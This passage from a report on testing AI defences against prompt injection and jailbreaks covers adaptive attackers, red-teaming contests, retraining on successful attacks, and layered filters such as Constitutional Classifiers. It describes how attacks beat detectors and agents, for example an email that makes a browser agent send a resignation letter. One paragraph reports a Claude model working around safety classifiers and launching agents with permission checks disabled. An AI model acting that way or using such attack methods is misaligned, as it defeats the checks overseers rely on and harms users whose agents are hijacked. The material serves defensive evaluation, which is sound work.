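Nasr and colleagues compared the search with the human contestants on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69%, while every scenario had at least one person who succeeded. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario while the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

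The contest also shows that a defence that sometimes fails can still stop most attempts. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON did not help GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, where 1.9% of submissions succeeded without it and 2.4% with it. The contestants did not know whether a defence was in place.

The twelve defences are not a representative sample of the defences a developer could use. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks in their scenarios would have been certain to fail against them. They add that such designs suit a limited range of tasks.

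### An earlier test with full access

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had broken eight defences for agents. Three were detectors, four changed the agent's input and one trained the model further. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attacker had full access to the models and the defences.

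Zhan and colleagues designed an attack for each defence. Against a detector, they optimised the text both to make the agent take the harmful action and to make the detector classify the text as harmless. One detector had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence, on every agent on which the researchers tested that defence. Ordinary attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent with no defence, so an evaluator who used only those attacks would have thought the undefended agent fairly safe.

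These results come from 100 test cases and from models that were already weak for their time. Nasr and colleagues' later results are more relevant to buyers of commercial models because the search that produced them needed no access to a model's internals.

### More tries or better ones

An adaptive attacker has two advantages over a static test: more tries, and the chance to learn from each reply. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, separated them. They had a language model write jailbreaks for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with ten tries at each harmful request. In one version of the test, the attacker saw the replies. In the other, it learned only that each try had failed. These are the results on 100 requests:

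| Defence | Static test | Ten tries, replies hidden | Ten tries, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 70% | 72% |
| The strongest they tested | 11% | 41% | 48% |

Most of the increase came from repetition, so hiding the reasons for a refusal may do little to protect a supplier from an attacker who can try again. The further gain from seeing the replies was too small to distinguish from chance, although a sample of 100 could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The attacker was also a small model, Mistral-7B, which may not have been able to learn much from a refusal. Nasr and colleagues saw a different pattern when they tested a reinforcement-learning attacker against Data Sentinel. The attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

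Static tests can also rank defences wrongly. In Bayoumi and colleagues' static test on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against spotlighting and 8.0% against a simple reminder of the model's safety obligations, so the two defences looked equally good. With ten tries, the attacker succeeded on 31.3% of requests against spotlighting and 16.3% against the reminder. The reminder was still not clearly the better defence, because it made the model refuse 22.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 13.6% for spotlighting.

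The gap between static and adaptive attack success rates varies from study to study. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against three of the defences, PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, well below most of the rates that Nasr and colleagues found for them. The studies used different models and attackers, so neither study's figure for MELON can be treated as its general success rate.

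Some defences do survive an attacker who adapts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from systems with nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but one that checked the model's answers in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This was a favourable case, because a developer can know in advance exactly which secrets must not leave the system, while most harmful answers are harder to define.

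### Old disguises and new arguments

The newest models resist many well-known tricks almost completely. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent 7,826 harmful requests to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In the static part, a program disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as encoding it or splitting it into pieces. In the adaptive part, an attacking model wrote several versions of each request, dropped the weak ones and built on the rest. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

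The disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The adaptive search worked on 8.52% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.02% for Fable 5. These rates have different denominators, because each disguise counts as a separate attempt while a whole search counts as one. The disguises worked on at most about 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, assuming every success involved a different request. The search could send more prompts per request, which explains part of the remaining difference.

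Most of the successful searches needed only one or two steps. Success apparently depended less on the number of revisions than on a plausible reason for the request, which the attacker wrote to fit each case. A fixed disguise changes how a request looks but doesn't give the model a new reason to answer it.

Fable 5 resisted the adaptive search better than Opus 4.8 almost entirely because it more often gave no answer. Across the attacks Franco used to compare the models, Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. Among the searches that got a reply, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Empty replies do stop attacks, but a buyer should find out whether legitimate users also get them.

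Franco later added Claude Fable 5.1 to the study. Search succeeded on 8.75% of requests. A single persuasive rewrite, made without seeing any reply from the model, succeeded on 7.63%, up from 0.42% with Fable 5. Some of this increase may be due to the attacker, because Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model. The tests did not include all the safeguards around Anthropic's own products, which would probably lower the rates.

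### Two versions of the same attacker

Anthropic's September 2026 system card shows what happens when only the attacker changes. Gray Swan's automated attacker, called Shade, writes prompt injections and improves them through search and reinforcement learning, with some help from people. Gray Swan built a stronger version, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic then reported results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. These are the rates without Anthropic's dedicated filters for prompt injection and with the models' thinking mode on:

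| Model | Older Shade: attempts | Older Shade: scenarios | Newer Shade: attempts | Newer Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the older Shade attacker, but the newer version succeeded far more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1. Fallback models answered many of the requests, so these figures describe products more than single models. The results for Sonnet 5's thinking mode also reversed. The older attacker succeeded slightly less often with thinking off (0.15%) than with it on, but the newer one succeeded about twice as often with it off (40.30%).

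A success rate therefore describes a system and an attacker together. If s(M, A) is the rate at which attacker A succeeds against system M, then the worst case is

max over A of s(M, A)

where A ranges over every attacker that the threat model allows. A test with one attacker gives a single value of s, and the maximum cannot be lower than that. Better attackers can raise this lower bound, as the newer Shade did for Opus 5 when it moved the figure from 2.68% to 90.93%. No number of failed attacks supplies an upper bound, so a low rate is only as convincing as the attacker behind it.

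### Whether such attackers are too strong

Anthropic says its Shade tests reflect a "deliberately permissive threat model". The attacker trains on the scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know which task and files an agent will be working with, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic regards the newer version of Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast of what customers will experience, but still plans to use it as its main coding benchmark.

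The objection about 200 attempts is weak when 90.93% of individual attempts succeed, because the attacker would usually need only one. The search used by Nasr and colleagues did not depend on an enormous number of tries either, since half of its successes against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 or fewer.

A more serious problem is that the newer Shade was trained on the 40 test scenarios. It may have learned details of them that would not help it elsewhere, and Anthropic does not report how it performs on coding scenarios it has never seen. But Shade also had a disadvantage that a real attacker could avoid, because Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones. Anyone with an account can practise privately on the current model, using a project similar to the victim's.

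Attacks also carry over between models. Anthropic's September browser tests used attacks from work on Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody had tailored them to Fable 5.1, but they succeeded against it in 10 of 110 scenarios when it had no safeguards.

Nasr and colleagues justify testing against strong attackers by pointing out that computer security has long judged systems by the worst case. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works. They gave their attackers ample computing power and deliberately did not study how much it takes to break each defence. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome in a day is not secure in the way that encryption is.

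This standard is right for judging what an attacker could do, and a buyer should assume that a determined attacker can get past any defence that adaptive attacks often beat. It is less useful for predicting how often attacks will succeed in practice, because most attackers are not determined and some will only use an old template. Estimating that frequency needs a different test. The expected frequency may be enough to judge a defence by if a successful injection could at worst spoil a summary, but the worst case should decide if a single success could expose a company's source code.

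### What to ask about a claimed defence

A supplier who claims that a defence works should be able to answer these questions about the test:

- What did the attacker know? They should have had at least the published description of the defence, and the detector's scores if outsiders can run their own copy. With MELON, knowledge of the design raised the success rate from 76% to 95%.
- How did the same attacker do without the defence? AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even when it was undefended, so a 0% success rate with a defence added would show nothing about the defence.
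- Was the success rate still rising when the test ended? Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 tries. A test that stops at ten may miss much of the risk.
- Did people try to break it, including some from outside the company? Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same.
- Did anyone read the results? A person should check a sample of the successes for attacks that merely fooled the scoring system, and a sample of the failures for harmful answers that the scoring system missed.
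- How recent is the attacker? A result from the older Shade would now be seriously misleading about Opus 5, even though it was accurate for the attacker used.

Limited hardware or time is a weak excuse for skipping an adaptive test on a small model. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacks on one consumer graphics card and used a laptop to grade the answers. Each harmful request took about four minutes, and their eight full adaptive tests took about 165 hours in total.

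## Red-teaming with people and machines, and retraining on the results

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, with people or software, to find its weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that other researchers had published. Developers run similar attacks on their own products, and often train the next version of the model on the attacks that worked. This retraining is a patch for known attacks, and it may or may not help against attacks that the red team missed.

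### Planning the exercise

*GreyZone* (2026), which examines automated red-teaming services, describes an attack by its objective, the violation the attacker wants to cause; its surface, the content or interface the attacker can reach; and its payload, the adversarial input the attacker places there. Organisers usually set the objective and the surface, and leave the payload to the red team. For the CV-screening tool, the objective might be to get an unqualified candidate onto the shortlist, with the CV as the only surface. The organisers should decide beforehand what evidence will count as a success, such as a changed shortlist.

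Testers must also choose which safeguards to leave on. For a public contest in late 2025, Dziemian and colleagues asked suppliers to turn off any separate filters so that the contest would compare the models themselves. A company about to launch a product needs a test with its filters on, since real attackers will face them. A second test without filters would show how much the company depends on them.

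Participants in that contest saw the agent's response to each attempt, but they didn't know which model they were attacking. The website gave every participant a different set of false names for the models, so a model's reputation could not attract or discourage attackers. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the attack success rate.

Rewards influence what a red team looks for. If organisers pay only for the number of successes, a participant's best plan may be to repeat one successful trick. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest to break AI agents, in which prizes also went to the fastest participants and to the first to break a model. The organiser, Gray Swan, set aside $5,000 for newcomers and $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused. The refusals each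 participant found had to differ meaningfully from one another.

Near-duplicate attacks are harder to remove than exact copies. Dziemian and colleagues deleted repeated attacks against the same model in the same scenario by comparing their hashes, short codes that are the same for identical texts. Changing a single letter produces a different hash, so reworded attacks stayed in. When the researchers later grouped successful attacks by similarity of meaning, the largest group contained 63 nearly identical ones, all from one person. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A count of successes would include all 63, although they amount to roughly one discovery.

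Public contests usually end on a date set in advance, whether or not the participants have run out of attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end, so twice as many attempts would probably have produced about twice as many successes.

That total is a poor guide to when to stop, however, because anyone with a working template can keep adding to it. Organisers can instead sort the successes by technique and watch how often a new technique appears. A standard statistical formula, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the probability that the next success will use a technique not yet seen:

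P(new technique) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of successful attacks, and f₁ is the number of techniques that appear exactly once among them. If 400 successes include eight techniques that appear once each, the estimate is 2%. The formula assumes that the same people keep searching in the same way, so a low figure may only mean that this team has run out of ideas, and another team or tool could still find new techniques.

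### Two public contests

| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Indirect injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

By these totals, about 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest. The figures are not comparable, because the models and scenarios differed and most attacks in the second contest also had to stay hidden from the user. In both contests, participants broke every model at least once.

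The spring contest let participants attack an agent directly, as its user, or indirectly, through material that it read. Software judged the attacks first, and participants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. (These rates are higher than 3% at least partly because they are per session, and a session can include several attempts.) The gap was wider when the goal was to make the agent take a prohibited action, with success rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. An organisation that tests an agent only through its chat window could therefore miss most of the risk.

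The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them against 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. A single attempt made the models violate their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. After ten attempts, most models had violated their rules in nearly every scenario. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on some model.

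In the late 2025 contest, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rates may be too low, because participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging and the rest counted as failures. But participants had good reason to submit any attack that worked, so the effect is probably small.

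Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks collected from weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong one, and a buyer should ask a supplier which models its test attacks first broke.

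Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models, so scores on an old round can soon go out of date. Reflection, the company behind Beam, is co-sponsoring a new three-week contest to attack production agents, which include the software around the model.

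### How long government experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems over two years. The Institute's experts record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, which the UK government describes as a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. For some kinds of malicious request, they needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) said the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

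Seven hours is still only about one working day, and the Institute's experts have found weaknesses in every system they tested. Protection varied with the subject. According to Davies, jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a buyer worried about fraud, for example, can't rely on a time measured for biology. Models with published weights were also 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

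Results from 2026 are similar. The Decoder reports that the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version, so it reached users without the Institute confirming that it fixed the weakness.

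The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. This comes from Penligent, a security company, which cites OpenAI's account of the tests. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and introduced measures against them, but the Institute expected further red-teaming to find similar attacks.

The effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This is consistent with the Institute's findings, because OpenAI had already acted on the attacks the Institute reported,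 and FAR.AI's result does not rule out a more expensive attack.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the late 2025 contest and receives its data for future tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also cites its separate evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which attackers could hijack more easily than leading American ones. In the contest, however, participants broke both DeepSeek V3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario they tried them on. A supplier's nationality is therefore no substitute for testing the particular model. CAISI also recommends adaptive tests, based on its earlier experiments.

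### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team for Atlas, a browser whose agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, repeating the process several times before it settles on a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage in finding attacks first.

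In the example OpenAI published, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. Other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in external reports.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attackers, concentrating on attacks that still work. By the time of the announcement, it had given one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and can add techniques that it sees real attackers use. The announcement contains no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online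 scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

Later work supplied figures. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker and several defending models at the same time. Each round of the training for indirect injection works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defending model and a harmful goal. It also picks material that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result.
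2. The attacker writes drafts, tests them on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the defender pursues the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also completes the user's task.
5. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

This follows the same logic as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training for image classifiers, except that a language model searches for the attacks. Without the reward for finishing the task, a defender could learn to resist attacks by giving up whenever anything looked suspicious.

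In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, so that the attacker would do better by probing each one. Many of the attacks that an early version of the attacker had found against one model failed when tried on eight others, which suggests that it had learned different strategies for different targets.

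OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, compared with 13% for humans. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

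Even with an automated attacker this strong, people are still needed. Wallace and colleagues point out that humans may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people succeeded in scenarios where the automated search had failed.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers sometimes cite the number of attacks they have found and trained on as evidence of a thorough job. A November 2026 study by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden gives a reason to doubt that number. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes how they ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. They retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen:

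| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 385 | 187 |
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith broke about twice as many practice tasks and found two-thirds more attacks, but the model trained on its attacks was hijacked more often. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. An attacker that finds a working trick, such as falsely claiming that the user's task is already complete, tends to reuse it across tasks. The target model is then retrained on thousands of versions of a few techniques and may learn little about the rest. By the researchers' measure, new attacks added little variety to either collection after the early part of the attackers' training.

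Both attackers had checks meant to force variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), the paper that introduced RL-Hammer, acknowledges that attackers tend to exploit such measures without becoming more varied. The hash that removed duplicates from the late 2025 contest also treats a reworded attack as a new one.

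Other work supports this explanation. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that successful attacks from a model without reinforcement learning were on average slightly more varied than those from the best attackers trained with it. Adding a reward for variety sometimes helped, but it also made training unstable, and some of the resulting attackers performed very poorly.

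The comparison used only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already worked on them when the model was unprotected. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 41 points for the 20-point difference. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the two collections differed in attacker as well as size, so the three test attacks may have resembled RL-Hammer's more closely. Training on samples of different sizes from one attacker's collection would separate these effects.

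The researchers' remedy, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new one. It also retrains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this retraining, standard attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against two small models. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 tries did better, but succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested this way.

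The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) before retraining. A difference of three tasks is good evidence against a large loss of usefulness, but it isn't evidence of a real gain. PIPETTE changes both the variety of the attacks and what the agent learns to do about them, so its low attack success rates can't be attributed to variety alone.

A developer can also look for more varied attacks by using several attackers. *AutoPI* (2026) sorts prompt injections into 34 techniques and counts how many of them each attacker uses successfully. In a test on one model, the best of three existing attackers succeeded with 22 techniques, and the three together succeeded with 28. The count tends to rise with the number of successful attacks, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size. A supplier that reports thousands of successful attacks should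 be able to say how many techniques they represent, and how well the retrained model resists techniques left out of its training.

### How much of the improvement comes from retraining

Newer models resist attacks better on several measures. When Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red on scenarios from the late 2025 contest, its success rate fell with each successive OpenAI model they tested, from GPT-5.3 onwards, and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues selected worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the gap between the two Gemini models may come from the choice of attacks, because contestants had developed some of them on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

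General improvements in ability seem to explain little of this. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found a correlation of −0.31, which was not statistically significant. Squaring it gives about 0.10, so ability would account for roughly a tenth of the variation between models. Davies reports almost the same figure, 0.097, for resistance to jailbreaks, and credits the gains to developers' investment in safeguards. Both comparisons are across models, so they do not rule out a larger effect within one company's range. In the late 2025 contest, the more capable Claude models were also more resistant.

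The most direct evidence for retraining is a controlled experiment by Wallace and colleagues on direct prompt injection. They trained defenders, based on a small GPT-5 model, against different kinds of attacker. Some attackers were fixed models, only some of which could test drafts on the defender, and others learned during training. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant. Retraining therefore works, and it works better when the attacks keep changing.

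In the full-sized model, the benefit extended partly to unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all coding tasks from training. The share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose to between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test. By contrast, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Grading errors may account for some of the remaining failures, but Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

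The gain was largest for attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, a class that an early version of GPT-Red had already found. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one set of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI had been training models for months on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red. This retraining is the most likely cause of such a large change, but the two models also differ in other ways. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities, so the added resistance does not appear to come from the model doing less.

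Retraining may explain less of the UK Institute's results, because its experts test the safeguards that companies use against misuse, which can include separate filters as well as the model's own training. Filters could therefore account for much of the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and the published times do not separate their effect from that of training. A developer could measure the contribution of retraining by training two otherwise identical models, one with the red team's attacks and one without, and having a new red team attack both with the filters turned off.

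## Filters and layers of defence

Retraining makes a model more resistant, but none of the retrained models described so far resists every attack. Many developers therefore add filters that can block the model's inputs, outputs or tool calls. In a layered defence, an attack must pass several safeguards to succeed. An extra layer helps more if it stops attacks that the others miss.

### Where the layers act

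In an example from Anthropic, a stranger sends an email with hidden text that tells an AI agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user then asks the agent to summarise the inbox. Safeguards can act at four points:

- On incoming content, a filter can read the email before the model acts on it. Anthropic calls its version a probe and runs probes on tool results in many of its products. Against jailbreaks, a similar filter can read the user's message.
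- Inside the model, training can teach it to treat the email as something to summarise rather than obey. The developer's standing instructions can reinforce this.
- On outputs, a filter can read the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. This suits jailbreaks, where the harm is in the text. It would do little against the email, because the summary may look normal.
- On tool calls, a classifier can examine the action that the model is about to take and block the forwarding of the messages.

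Anthropic combines probes with a tool-call classifier in "auto mode", now the default permission setting in its coding agent, Claude Code.

A tool-call filter works only if every action passes through it, and a model can sometimes bypass one even when there is no attacker. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Developers should therefore put the filter where the model can't switch it off.

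### When miss rates multiply

Suppose that one layer misses a share m₁ of attacks and another misses a share m₂. If their failures are independent, the share that passes both is

m₁ × m₂

If layers fail independently, two that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, and a third would reduce that to 0.1%. Independence means that an attack that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other attack to pass the next. If the layers are not independent, the combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate among attacks that have already passed the first.

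That rate is often higher than the average. Two detectors trained on the same collection of attacks, for example, will tend to miss the same new ones. If two layers miss exactly the same 10%, the second adds nothing. For cases in between, a correlation ρ between their failures gives

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a modest correlation of 0.3, then 3.7% of attacks pass both, nearly four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

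An attack has to get past both the probes, which check incoming data, and the tool-call classifier, which checks outgoing actions. Anthropic argues that it would therefore have to defeat each one independently, but checking different things doesn't make their failures statistically independent. The second check helps when a politely worded email gets past the probes, because forwarding a month of messages still looks suspicious. It helps less when the attacker presents the harmful action as a normal part of the job, as many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests did.

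*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes a second model that checks whether each action proposed by Google's browser agent serves the user's goal, and can veto it. The second model sees information about the action but not the unfiltered web page, so unlike the main model, it isn't directly exposed to instructions on the page. The page can still influence which action the main model proposes, and a harmful action that resembles the user's task could pass the check.

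Average miss rates are also less informative against an adaptive attacker, who will keep only the attacks that pass every layer. Feedback about which layer blocked an attempt makes the attacker's search easier. Suppose two independent layers each let through one text in 100. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 tries on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked the text, and the attacker can solve the layers one at a time, the number could be closer to 200. A system should therefore give outsiders the same response whichever layer blocked them.

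Each layer also adds mistakes. If two filters each independently block 2% of harmless requests, together they block almost 4%.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-known filters against jailbreaks are the Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model uses it to write many example requests and answers, which the developers vary by translating and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train two classifiers on these examples, one to read the user's input and another to read the answer as the model generates it.

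Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

The usual figures for refusals and computation come from a later version than the one tested in the 3,000 hours of failed attacks, so those attacks are not evidence about the later version. On 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a model, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals in real use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

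In a week-long public test in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get a model to answer eight forbidden questions. The filters made success rare, but four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads the whole exchange because an answer can look harmless until it is read with the question, for example when the two share a code. To save computation, one classifier reads the model's internal state to screen all traffic, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that needs more computation.

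This arrangement, called a cascade, doesn't follow the multiplication rule, because the expensive classifier never sees an attack that the cheap one has missed. If the first stage misses 5% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the cascade misses

5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%

If both classifiers checked everything, either could block it, and their failures were independent, 0.5% of attacks would get past both. The cascade's advantage is that a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can reduce that stage's misses by setting it to flag anything slightly suspicious.

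Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and a fortyfold reduction in computation over running the full exchange classifier on everything. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, attackers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Researchers have since got past filters of this kind.

### What the probes added in coding tests

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives results with and without probes, which makes it possible to check the multiplication rule. These are the attempt-level success rates of the stronger Shade attacker, Gray Swan's automated red-teaming tool, in 40 coding scenarios. The fourth column divides the rate with probes by the rate without them:

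| Model | Without probes | With probes | Share remaining | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 84.94% | 17.00% | 20% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% | 35 of 40 |
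| Claude Sonnet 5, no thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 93% | 40 of 40 |

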